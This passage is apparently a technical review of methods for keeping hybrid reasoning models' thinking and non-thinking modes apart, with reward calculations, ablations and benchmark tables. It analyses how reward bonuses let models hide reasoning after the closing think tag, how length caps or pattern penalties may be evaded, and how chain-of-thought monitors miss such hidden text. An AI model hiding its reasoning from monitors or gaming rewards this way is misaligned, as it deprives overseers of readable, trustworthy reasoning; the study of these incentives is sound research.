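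Most of TNT's savings came from shorter thinking rather than from skipping it. The small model's thinking responses averaged 6,736 tokens, about half the original length. If the model had thought on every question and averaged that length, it would still have saved 6,000 of the 6,843 tokens that TNT saved. By the same calculation, shorter thinking accounts for about 88% of the saving on DeepScaleR and 70% on the 7-billion-weight model. These shares are probably underestimates, because the questions the model still thinks about tend to be harder.

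TNT's cap doesn't apply to thinking responses, so something else must have shortened them. One possible cause is the general training limit of 16,000 tokens. The original small model averaged 16,865 tokens on AIME24 when allowed 32,000, and a response cut off by the limit during training gets no reward. Zhang and colleagues gave the same explanation when ordinary GRPO shortened that model's MATH500 responses from 4,887 tokens to about 3,500.

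But the training limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gan and colleagues' ablation run presumably had the same limit, and its token use on AIME24 never settled at a lower level. The limit may help indirectly by keeping long reasoning in thinking mode, where it earns the model no bonus. A run with ordinary GRPO, no label bonus and no length limit would help separate these effects, but Gan and colleagues didn't publish one.

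They did compare TNT with ThinkPrune, a method that cuts off every training response at a fixed length and has no separate modes. On DeepScaleR, the most heavily pruned version scored 42.0% with 4,003 tokens, close to TNT's 43.5% with 3,908. TNT had a clearer lead on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 41.0% against 35.6% to 36.7% for the three ThinkPrune versions. Depending on the model, a developer who only wants to save tokens may not need a label bonus.

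### Is the solution part a good yardstick?

TNT relies on the solution part being free of reasoning and about as long as a direct answer. Zhang and colleagues happen to have measured both properties in the original distilled models, on the questions for which AdaptThink later chose non-thinking mode:

| Original model | Text | Average length | Contains marker words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solution part after thinking | 1,799 tokens | 9.5% |
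| 1.5B | Direct answer | 665 tokens | 8.2% |
| 7B | Solution part after thinking | 321 tokens | 0.7% |
| 7B | Direct answer | 341 tokens | 0.9% |

The assumption holds well for the larger model. For the smaller one, which Gan and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the solution parts were on average 2.7 times as long as direct answers. A cap set at twice the length of the solution parts would average about 3,600 tokens, more than five times the length of a typical direct answer. Almost a tenth of the solution parts also contained marker words, though some of those words may be harmless.

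A few runaway solutions could explain the high average. If four solution parts are 500 tokens long and a fifth gets stuck in a loop for 8,000 tokens, the mean is 2,000 and the cap is 4,000. Using the median instead would give a cap of 1,000. Nobody seems to have tested this easy change to TNT.

The cap also may not need to vary by question as much as Gan and colleagues suggest. Their second example is a hard counting problem, on which the original model wrote 11,156 tokens of thinking but only a 671-token solution. TNT's cap based on that solution would be 1,342 tokens, not much higher than the 958 for the nested fraction. A uniform cap of 1,000 tokens would catch the hidden chain in both cases and still allow solutions of the lengths shown.

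Two examples can't settle this, and the averages for GSM8K and AIME suggest the opposite. The missing experiment is TNT with its own rewards and one well-chosen cap for all questions. The published ablation removes the cap, so it shows that a cap helps but not that each question needs its own. The comparison with AdaptThink doesn't isolate the effect of per-question caps either, because the two methods also use different bonuses and sampling.

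TNT itself uses a uniform cap of 1,000 tokens when none of the sampled responses uses thinking mode. This should happen most often on easy questions, where a chain of thought is most likely to be short enough to fit under the cap.

### Reasoning that fits under the cap

The clearest weakness of any length limit is that it misses short hidden thinking. TNT allows a non-thinking response to be twice as long as an ordinary solution, so a model can use as many tokens for hidden reasoning as for the solution. On the nested fraction, that leaves 479 tokens for reasoning, enough to try a second method or check the arithmetic. A correct response with this hidden reasoning still earns 2 points, compared with 1 if the same reasoning is in a thinking block.

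The published rewards show how reliably the reasoning has to fit. As before, let p be the model's accuracy when it reasons, and let s be the chance that a response with hidden thinking stays within the cap. If accuracy doesn't depend on length, the expected reward for hidden thinking is:

$$s(3p - 1) - 2(1 - s) = s(3p + 1) - 2$$

This exceeds p, the expected reward for open thinking, when s is greater than (p + 2)/(3p + 1), which is about 82% when p = 0.8. TNT therefore removes the incentive to hide long, unpredictable chains of reasoning, as AutoThink's models did, but not the incentive to hide brief checks that nearly always fit within the length limit.

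That is analysis, and the evidence doesn't settle whether trained models behave this way. A more informative test than the ablation's marker counts would compare TNT's non-thinking responses with the original model's direct answers to the same questions, measuring both accuracy and the number of approaches attempted.

A length cap used in training no longer applies when people use the model, so the length of its responses depends on what the model learned in training. One result suggests that responses don't always stay within the cap once it is removed. The DeepScaleR model trained with TNT averaged 2,779 tokens in its non-thinking responses on AIME24, compared with 812 to 1,206 on three other test sets. That average probably comes from very few responses, since the model never used non-thinking mode on AIME25.

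### Honest answers that are too long

A length limit can also punish a response that contains no hidden thinking. Under TNT, a correct direct answer over the cap gets −2, while a wrong guess within the cap gets −1. On a question that needs a long direct solution, the model would do better to guess briefly than to write out the solution, and better still to use thinking mode.

This could make the model avoid non-thinking mode on questions it can answer directly. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time in either mode. A direct answer within the cap then has an expected reward of 1.85, compared with 0.95 for open thinking. But if more than about 23% of direct answers exceed the cap, open thinking has the higher expected reward, even though it does not improve accuracy. This too is a calculation from the rewards, not an observation.

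This may help explain why the small TNT model used non-thinking mode in only 13% of its responses, compared with 29% for AutoThink's last stage. A more favourable explanation is that TNT stops the model from using the non-thinking label on questions it needs to reason about. The 7-billion-weight model used non-thinking mode much more. This fits both explanations, because that model is better at answering directly and its solution parts give a tighter but more reliable cap.

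There is evidence that punishing long responses can disrupt training, though it comes from an ordinary reasoning model. *DAPO* warns that penalizing unfinished responses can punish sound reasoning just for its length. Excluding those responses from training instead of punishing them raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Later, adding a gradual length penalty raised it from 38% to 41%. *VL Norm* (2025) had less success with the gradual penalty on the number puzzle Countdown, where the penalty produced the shortest responses but limited exploration and performance.

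### Could the cap drift upwards?

TNT recalculates its caps from the current model throughout training, and its reward does not limit the length of the solution part in thinking mode. If solution parts grow longer, perhaps because the model starts to recheck its work there, the caps for non-thinking responses rise too.

The cap could loosen gradually. Suppose solution parts average 500 tokens, giving a cap of 1,000, and non-thinking responses grow to 750 tokens because a little hidden reasoning improves accuracy. The same weights produce the text after the closing tag in both modes, so hidden reasoning could spread to the solution parts. If those also reach 750 tokens, the cap rises to 1,500, leaving room for more hidden reasoning.

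This problem remains hypothetical. The length of a thinking response's solution part doesn't affect that response's own reward, so GRPO doesn't directly encourage longer solutions. The ablation shows no sign of drift either. The share of responses containing marker words fell from 7.2% at step 300 to 5.1% at step 500. But Gan and colleagues don't report how the caps changed, and a longer run might behave differently.

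A developer could prevent drift by calculating the caps once from the original model. AdaptThink does something similar for accuracy, by sampling the original model's responses to every training question beforehand. But any flaws in the original solution parts, such as the smaller model's long averages, would then affect the caps throughout training.

### Fitting the penalty to the difficulty

A program can judge a question's difficulty by how often the model gets it right, instead of using solution parts. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Think Dense, Not Long* to shorten visible reasoning. They don't study hidden thinking, but the problem they identify in simple length penalties would also affect a penalty on non-thinking responses.

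With a simple length penalty, a correct response earns 1 point minus a small amount per token, and a wrong response earns 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, which includes the wrong responses. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct and average 2,000 tokens. The wrong responses carry no length penalty, so the average penalty across the group is only 500 tokens' worth. A correct response of 1,000 tokens is half as long as the average correct response, but its penalty is still larger than the group average, so the length part of its advantage is negative.

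Peng and colleagues compare each correct response's length only with those of other correct responses, then multiply the resulting adjustment by the share of correct responses in the group. The pressure to be brief is therefore a quarter as strong on a question the model solves a quarter of the time as on one it always solves.

They tested both versions on the 1.5-billion-weight distilled model:

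| | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME25 accuracy | AIME25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Training without a length penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Simple length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Penalty adjusted for difficulty | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

The simple penalty did the most damage on the easiest test set, where it cut the average response to 421 tokens and lowered accuracy by 5 points. This is surprising, since Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too strict on hard questions and too lenient on easy ones. The model trained with the adjusted penalty avoided the accuracy loss and still used fewer tokens than it did before training.

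### Side effects on the reasoning that people can read

People may also learn less from shorter reasoning about why a model gave its answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using ThinkPrune and two other methods of shortening reasoning on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think. Qwen3-8B is the only hybrid model of the three, and all the methods acted on visible reasoning, not on non-thinking responses.

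They measured faithfulness by asking other language models to predict how the trained model would answer a related question, first without seeing its reasoning on the original question and then with it. If a_no and a_cot are the two prediction accuracies, the score is:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

For example, if the reasoning raises prediction accuracy from 60% to 73%, it adds 13 of the 40 missing percentage points, for a score of 32.5%.

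The largest reported cut in Qwen3-4B's reasoning, 75%, came from a penalty that compares each response's length with the lengths of the others in its group. Correct responses gain reward if they are among the shortest and lose it if they are among the longest. Wrong responses can lose reward for length but can't gain it for being short. The penalty also lowered the faithfulness score from 32.7% to 23.0%.

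The same penalty had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B's score, raising it from 29.8% to 33.1% while shortening the model's reasoning by 65%. Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting. Shorter reasoning is therefore usually, but not always, less faithful.

Most of the loss came from less consistent answers, not from missing information in the reasoning. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer more than 60% of the time, whatever its reasoning contains. Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) but only moderately with changes in length (0.46).

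Monitorability, or whether a reader of the reasoning can tell that something improper influenced the answer, held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models cues such as a user's political leanings or a claim that most doctors prefer a particular wrong diagnosis. The models trained for brevity acknowledged these cues about as often as the original models did, except under very heavy compression. Acknowledging a cue may take only a sentence, so a short chain of thought usually has room for it.

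The monitor in these tests read only the text between the think tags. With hidden thinking, that text would be empty, and the monitor would miss any admission the model made after the closing tag. A cap could therefore make a model easier to monitor if it moves reasoning back into the thinking block, but not if it only shortens the hidden reasoning. Nobody seems to have tested this on a model trained with TNT or on SmolLM3 with the overlong penalty.

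## Can training data or model architecture keep the two modes apart?

Better training data, or separate weights for each mode, can remove most of the reasoning markers from non-thinking responses. However, accuracy in that mode often drops, and responses to hard problems can still be long. A length cap penalises hidden thinking after the model has written it, whereas the methods below are mostly meant to reduce how much it writes by giving it a distinct way of answering when it doesn't think.

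### Teaching two styles before reinforcement learning

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025), the method with the least hidden thinking in Gan and colleagues' comparison, first fine-tunes the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on two answers to each question. A long answer from DeepSeek-R1 follows a "think" token, and a concise answer from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model for mathematics, follows a "short" token. This makes the model about equally likely to write either kind of answer, so reinforcement learning has both to compare.

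The reward used after fine-tuning still includes a bonus for the "short" label. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct thinking answer 1 − γ (with γ between 0 and 1), and any wrong answer −1. If p is the model's accuracy when it reasons, open thinking has an expected reward of 2p − 1 − γp and hidden thinking 2p − 1. Hidden thinking therefore has a higher expected reward on every question. Fine-tuning probably makes the model try it less often. The model has learned to answer briefly, like a chat model, after the "short" token, so GRPO rarely samples hidden thinking to reinforce. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested directly.

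Gan and colleagues put the fine-tuning data at about 2 million examples, some 50 times the roughly 40,000 problems used for reinforcement learning. That is consistent with the largest dataset Fang and colleagues tried, which has about a million questions. They also tried one with 97,000 questions, and the model trained on it scored almost the same on MATH500: 72.1% in short mode, compared with 72.8% for the largest dataset, and 83.4% in thinking mode, compared with 83.6%. A much smaller dataset might be enough, although no comparison shows how much hidden thinking remains after training on each dataset.

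The other complaint about Thinkless is that it rarely skips thinking. It did so in only 2% of its responses in Gan and colleagues' tests, but those tests used mostly hard problems. Fang and colleagues' own results look different:

| Test set | Responses in short mode | Accuracy, before → after | Average tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 28.0% → 27.3% | 18,063 → 7,099 |
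| MATH500 | 48% | 86.1% → 81.8% | 5,675 → 2,555 |
| GSM8K | 87% | 83.5% → 84.2% | 1,919 → 624 |

The model often uses short mode on grade-school problems and never on olympiad-level ones, which is roughly what a developer would want. However, it loses four points on MATH500.

### A separate weight for the first token

Thinkless also changes GRPO. Because of GRPO's length averaging, the one token that chooses the mode has very little weight, and even less in a long response. Fang and colleagues take that token out of the average:

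$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{i,0} + \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathcal{L}_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\right)\right]$$

G is the number of responses sampled for a question. L_{i,0} is the usual GRPO term for the mode token of response i, and L_{i,t} is the term for each of the T_i tokens after it. The last term discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. Fang and colleagues add α, a fixed weight for the mode token, and set it to 1/1000.

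If a short answer has 500 tokens and a thinking answer has 10,000, standard GRPO gives the mode token a weight of about 0.002 in the short answer and 0.0001 in the thinking answer. The short answer therefore has twenty times as much influence on the choice of mode. The new objective sets both weights to 0.001.

With standard GRPO, fewer than 10 of the 1,024 responses in each update used thinking after 120 updates. With the separate weight, the model thought more often at first, because its short answers were still poor, and then less often as they improved.

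A much larger α is not a good idea. At 0.5, the model's choice of mode became fixed early, and Fang and colleagues warn that the model can then assign a question to thinking mode before learning to answer it briefly.

### When one mode disappears

A remedy for hidden thinking can create the opposite risk, mode collapse, for instance by making non-thinking mode so strict that it never gets a good reward.

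*AdaThinking-E*, the document-reading method whose model stopped thinking on every question under plain GRPO, also includes a deliberate collapse that shows how never thinking affects accuracy. One version rewarded the model throughout training for being certain about its choice of mode, and the model ended up never thinking. It scored 87.8% on ChartQA, a fairly easy chart-reading test, only 1.3 points below the full method. On the harder OCR-Reasoning test, it scored 18.7%, compared with 26.5% for the full method, so a developer who tested only on easy questions could miss the collapse.

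The full method rewards uncertainty first and certainty later. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the mode token:

$$H = -\left(p_{\text{think}}\log_2 p_{\text{think}} + p_{\text{non}}\log_2 p_{\text{non}}\right)$$

The main part of the mode token's reward is w[(1 − s)H + s(1 − H)]. H measures the model's uncertainty about which mode to use, from 0 when it always picks the same one to 1 when both are equally likely. The weight w is larger for the mode that is getting more answers right. During training, s rises from near 0 to near 1, which shifts the reward from uncertainty to certainty, so the model tries both modes before it commits. With the best settings, the trained model thought on 24% of questions in ChartQA, the easier test, and 62% in OCR-Reasoning, the harder one. Rewarding uncertainty throughout training worked badly, with the model thinking on 76% of ChartQA questions and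 48% of OCR-Reasoning questions.

*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attributes collapse to two features of GRPO. One is the length averaging that Thinkless corrects for the mode token. The other is the comparison of answers within a group, which can turn a bonus for short answers into a penalty for correct answers that use thinking.

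They fix the second problem by calculating the advantages from correctness alone and adding the bonus afterwards. In the earlier group where AutoThink's label bonus gave a correct thinking response an advantage of −0.30, all three correct responses would now get +0.58, and the two non-thinking ones would get a small extra δ. Training still favours skipping the thinking, but it no longer penalises correct answers that include thinking.

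To address the length problem, they weight each response in proportion to its length raised to the power −β. Setting β = 1 favours short responses much as GRPO does, while β = 0 weights all responses equally. They also multiply the mode token's contribution by a separate factor, as Thinkless does in a different way.

Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, their model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 using 17,762 tokens, while a version that always thinks scored 65.6% using 29,936. Their model skipped thinking on 12.5% of the AIME problems and 77.6% of MATH500. Thinkless and AdaptThink, trained from the same starting point, used the two modes in similar proportions and didn't collapse either, but they were less accurate.

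This doesn't solve hidden thinking, because a response that reasons in non-thinking mode still receives δ. Training on examples with empty thinking blocks doesn't ensure direct answers either. Xu and colleagues trained one baseline only on non-thinking examples, with answers written by the chat model DeepSeek-V3-0324, and it still averaged 10,464 tokens on AIME 2024.

A model can also collapse into thinking on every question, as AutoThink's did under its basic reward. *HiPO* (Deng, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to prevent this. If the average score of non-thinking responses to a question is below the thinking average by no more than 1% of the thinking average, HiPO adds that 1% to the non-thinking average when calculating which mode to encourage. For example, if the thinking average is 1.000 and the non-thinking average is 0.995, the non-thinking average becomes 1.005, and HiPO encourages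 non-thinking.

HiPO then grades each answer only against others in the same mode. This separates the choice of mode from the quality of the answer, but responses with hidden thinking still score higher than direct answers in their group if they are right more often.

Plain GRPO doesn't always lead to collapse. When Deng and colleagues applied it to their fine-tuned Qwen3 model, the share of thinking responses on HumanEval, a programming test, rose only from 54% to 59%.

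### Changing the mix of training data

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* provides the most systematic evidence on training data. The evidence comes from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, with thinking examples from DeepSeek-R1 and non-thinking examples from NuminaMath, a collection of worked solutions. The experiments included no reinforcement learning, so they show how cleanly a model learns the two modes but not whether the separation survives later training.

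The experiments compared two schedules. Mixed training shuffles both kinds of example together. Two-phase training uses only thinking examples first and then the mixture, which is also the order that Qwen3's developers followed. For Qwen2.5-7B in non-thinking mode on MATH500, the results were:

| Training examples | Mixed: tokens | Mixed: accuracy | Two-phase: tokens | Two-phase: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
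| 20,000 | 2,214 | 60.1% | 871 | 47.3% |
| 40,000 | 1,438 | 62.1% | 799 | 43.5% |
| 80,000 | 1,086 | 63.2% | 640 | 51.9% |
| 140,000 | 776 | 63.9% | 586 | 63.6% |

More data shortened the responses under both schedules, and two-phase training shortened them further. But two-phase training also lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 points at the three smaller dataset sizes, and only at 140,000 examples was there almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit was smaller on Llama, where two-phase training with 140,000 examples shortened responses by 49 tokens and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

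The paper suggests that long thinking examples dominate mixed training and keep the model from learning to be brief. If the model can already reason, the second phase only has to teach it when to do so. This explanation is plausible, but the paper says it is untested.

Thinkless trains on both a thinking and a non-thinking answer to each question, which seems to be a disadvantage for keeping the modes apart. With 40,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1,438 tokens in non-thinking mode when each question had both kinds of answer, and 943 when the two kinds came from different questions. Accuracy was about 62% either way. At 20,000 and 80,000 examples, separating the questions lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of accuracy as comparable. On Llama, separating the questions hardly changed the length. Thinkless pairs its examples to make both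 modes available on every question, so a developer might sensibly accept slightly longer answers.

The last factor is the share of non-thinking examples. Raising it from about half to two thirds, with the total fixed at 80,000 examples, cut Qwen2.5-7B's non-thinking responses on MATH500 from 1,086 tokens to 761. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.8%. Raising the share to four fifths did not shorten responses further.

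Training on a smaller share of thinking examples hurts performance on hard problems. As that share fell from two in three to one in three and then one in five, Qwen2.5-7B's thinking-mode accuracy on AIME24 fell from 31.3% to 25.0% and then 20.6%. Llama's fell from 19.3% to 13.3% and then 5.3%. The paper describes thinking mode as largely unaffected, which is fair for MATH500 but not for AIME24.

The final recipe combines two-phase training with 140,000 paired examples, because pairing lets the same set of questions supply twice as many. Compared with mixed training on 80,000, it changed non-thinking mode as follows:

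| | MATH500, before → after | MMLU-STEM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 1,086 → 586 | 2,014 → 957 |
| Marker words in total | 5,917 → 522 | 24,653 → 4,017 |
| Accuracy | 63.2% → 63.6% | 81.0% → 60.6% |

On MATH500, this looks like a clear success, although the larger dataset accounts for about 310 of the 500 tokens saved. On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, accuracy fell by 20 points. The most likely explanation is that the earlier model had been reasoning in non-thinking mode, and that removing this hidden thinking also removed the accuracy gained from it. The earlier model's 81% in that mode was close to the 85% it scored with thinking on, and well above the original chat model's 66%.

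Even the successful hybrid is less accurate in non-thinking mode than the model it was trained from. Before it was trained to think, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75% on MATH500 in 609 tokens. The hybrid's non-thinking mode scores 11 points lower with responses of about the same length.

### Path-Lock Expert: separate components for each mode

*Path-Lock Expert* argues that training data can only partly separate the two modes if the same weights have to produce both kinds of answer, so it gives each mode some weights of its own.

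Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately after the attention step. Path-Lock Expert copies the feed-forward network in every layer, so that there is one for thinking and one for non-thinking. Everything else is shared. If r is the chosen mode, h is a token's activations after attention and Norm is a standard rescaling step, the layer computes:

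$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \text{MLP}_r(\text{Norm}(h))$$

A tag in the user's prompt sets r once, for all layers and the whole response. In training, a thinking example never changes the non-thinking network, and vice versa, but both kinds change the shared parts. The user has to choose the mode, so this method doesn't help a model decide when to think.

The main test fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct with and without the extra networks, on 27,000 examples of each mode. In non-thinking mode, the results were:

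| Test set | Ordinary model: accuracy | Tokens | Markers per response | Path-Lock: accuracy | Tokens | Markers per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 35.3% | 8,665 | 6.01 | 44.7% | 4,101 | 0.35 |
| MATH500 | 83.3% | 1,040 | 0.15 | 82.4% | 702 | 0.05 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.0% | 2,514 | 5.34 | 45.9% | 736 | 0.23 |

Thinking-mode accuracy on AIME24 was about the same with the extra networks (61.3%) as without them (60.0%). The paper also reports large gains on Qwen2.5-7B, but that comparison is less reliable. The ordinary model's MATH500 figures are identical to those in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, so the two models may have been trained on different data.

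These reductions are impressive, and they come with higher accuracy on the hardest test. However, the non-thinking training answers came from a larger Qwen3 model, and the researchers discarded any that contained marker words. Both models learned from the same filtered answers, so the comparison between them is fair, but the marker counts don't measure how much either model reasons without using those words. An average of 4,101 tokens is long for a direct answer to an AIME problem.

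Another experiment suggests that the 44.7% accuracy depends a lot on reasoning that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already learned. When Path-Lock Expert was trained from Qwen3-4B-Base instead, which has had no training in reasoning or chat, its non-thinking mode averaged 1,244 tokens on AIME24 and got only 3.3% right. A separate model trained only on the non-thinking examples scored about the same, at 4.7%. So the architecture separates the modes about as well as two separate models would, but it doesn't make direct answers to hard problems more accurate.

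In a further test, a stronger model rewrote the non-thinking training answers without any reasoning. After training on these answers, accuracy on AIME24 fell from 40.0% to 3.3%. The paper presents this as evidence that the gains come from the architecture and not from imitating a good teacher, but they could equally have come from reasoning left in the original answers. The paper's labels also leave some doubt about whether both runs started from the same model, so neither explanation is secure.

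The main drawback is memory use. The extra networks raise the number of weights to about 1.67 times the original, whereas two complete models would double it. Only one network runs for each response, so the computation per token stays the same. The current implementation can't process thinking and non-thinking requests in the same batch, which would be inconvenient for a busy service.

### Releasing separate models

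The most complete way to separate the modes is to release two models, as Qwen did after its first hybrids. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is a non-thinking update to a hybrid, and the Qwen3-VL models, which accept images, came in "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions. Hugging Face, an outsider to Qwen, attributes the change to instability when both modes are trained together.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct's long responses on AIME24 were also hard to shorten. An instruction not to think cut the average by only a fifth, to 7,950 tokens, and lowered accuracy from 63% to 57%. On GPQA Diamond the model averaged only 445 tokens, so its long reasoning seems limited to mathematics.

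Qwen's 2026 models are hybrids again. In *Beyond Correctness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 in both modes, along with models from other developers. They used another language model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, as a judge to check 2,415 responses per mode for four faults. The most common was "chain-of-thought leakage", meaning draft analysis, self-correction or thinking markers in the visible answer. In non-thinking mode, this is close to hidden thinking. In thinking mode, the judge read only the final response, not the thinking block.

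| Model | Leakage, non-thinking | Leakage, thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 26.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.3% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 1.9% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The Qwen3-VL figures probably come from the separate Instruct and Thinking versions. If so, releasing separate models did not visibly reduce leakage in non-thinking mode, since the later hybrids leaked about as often.

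These are the closest published figures to a rate of hidden thinking in closed models, but they aren't rates for ordinary use because the researchers chose prompts that tend to provoke the faults, especially in non-thinking mode. One of the tested models also served as the judge, and its own score was among the lowest.

The exception is GPT-5.5, which kept visible reasoning almost entirely out of its non-thinking answers. It also had the largest accuracy gap between modes of all the models tested, scoring 59.2% without thinking and 74.9% with it. We would expect such a gap if hidden thinking raises the other models' non-thinking scores, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

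### Penalising the pattern instead of the length

*Beyond Correctness* also tests a penalty for text that looks like reasoning, similar to the one Tu and colleagues suggested for AutoThink. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise the four faults, then used it during reinforcement learning. A correct answer scores 1 point, minus 0.05 for leakage, 0.05 for needless repetition, and 0.02 each for self-contradiction and unsupported "performative" reasoning, with the total deduction capped at 0.1. A wrong answer scores 0. To save computation, the program checks only a random 60% of responses.

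Such a small penalty can't make a direct answer the better choice when reasoning helps a lot. If the model is 80% accurate with reasoning and 40% accurate without it, a response with leaked reasoning still has an expected reward of about 0.78, compared with 0.40 for a direct answer. The penalty matters most on easy questions, where the model needs reasoning least, so it discourages reasoning in a sensible place. The effect is largest there because GRPO magnifies small differences between responses that are all correct. If one of four correct responses loses 0.05, its advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had been the only wrong one.

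The researchers trained two Qwen3-VL Instruct models with and without the penalty. The accuracy figures are averages over ten other tests of mathematics, logic and document reading.

| | 4B: leakage | 4B: accuracy | 8B: leakage | 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 75.8% | 23.4% | 76.7% |
| Correctness reward only | 33.8% | 77.9% | 31.5% | 79.6% |
| Correctness and pattern penalty | 24.5% | 76.0% | 17.2% | 78.9% |

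Rewarding only correctness made leakage more common, as it did in SmolLM3. The penalty reversed this. On the larger model, it cut leakage well below the starting level while keeping about three-quarters of the accuracy gain, but the smaller model lost nearly all of its gain. *Beyond Correctness* suggests that a small model may need to explore and correct itself to reach the right answer, while a larger one can more easily write a clean solution.

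This approach catches short hidden thinking that would fit under a length cap, and it doesn't punish a direct answer for being long. But the model could learn to reason in ways that escape detection, as it could with a penalty on marker words. A different model, Seed-2.0-Pro, judged the final results, which is some protection. However, it was also one of three models that labelled the penalty model's training data, so the two may miss the same cases. A better check would be to count by hand the approaches tried in a sample of the "clean" responses.
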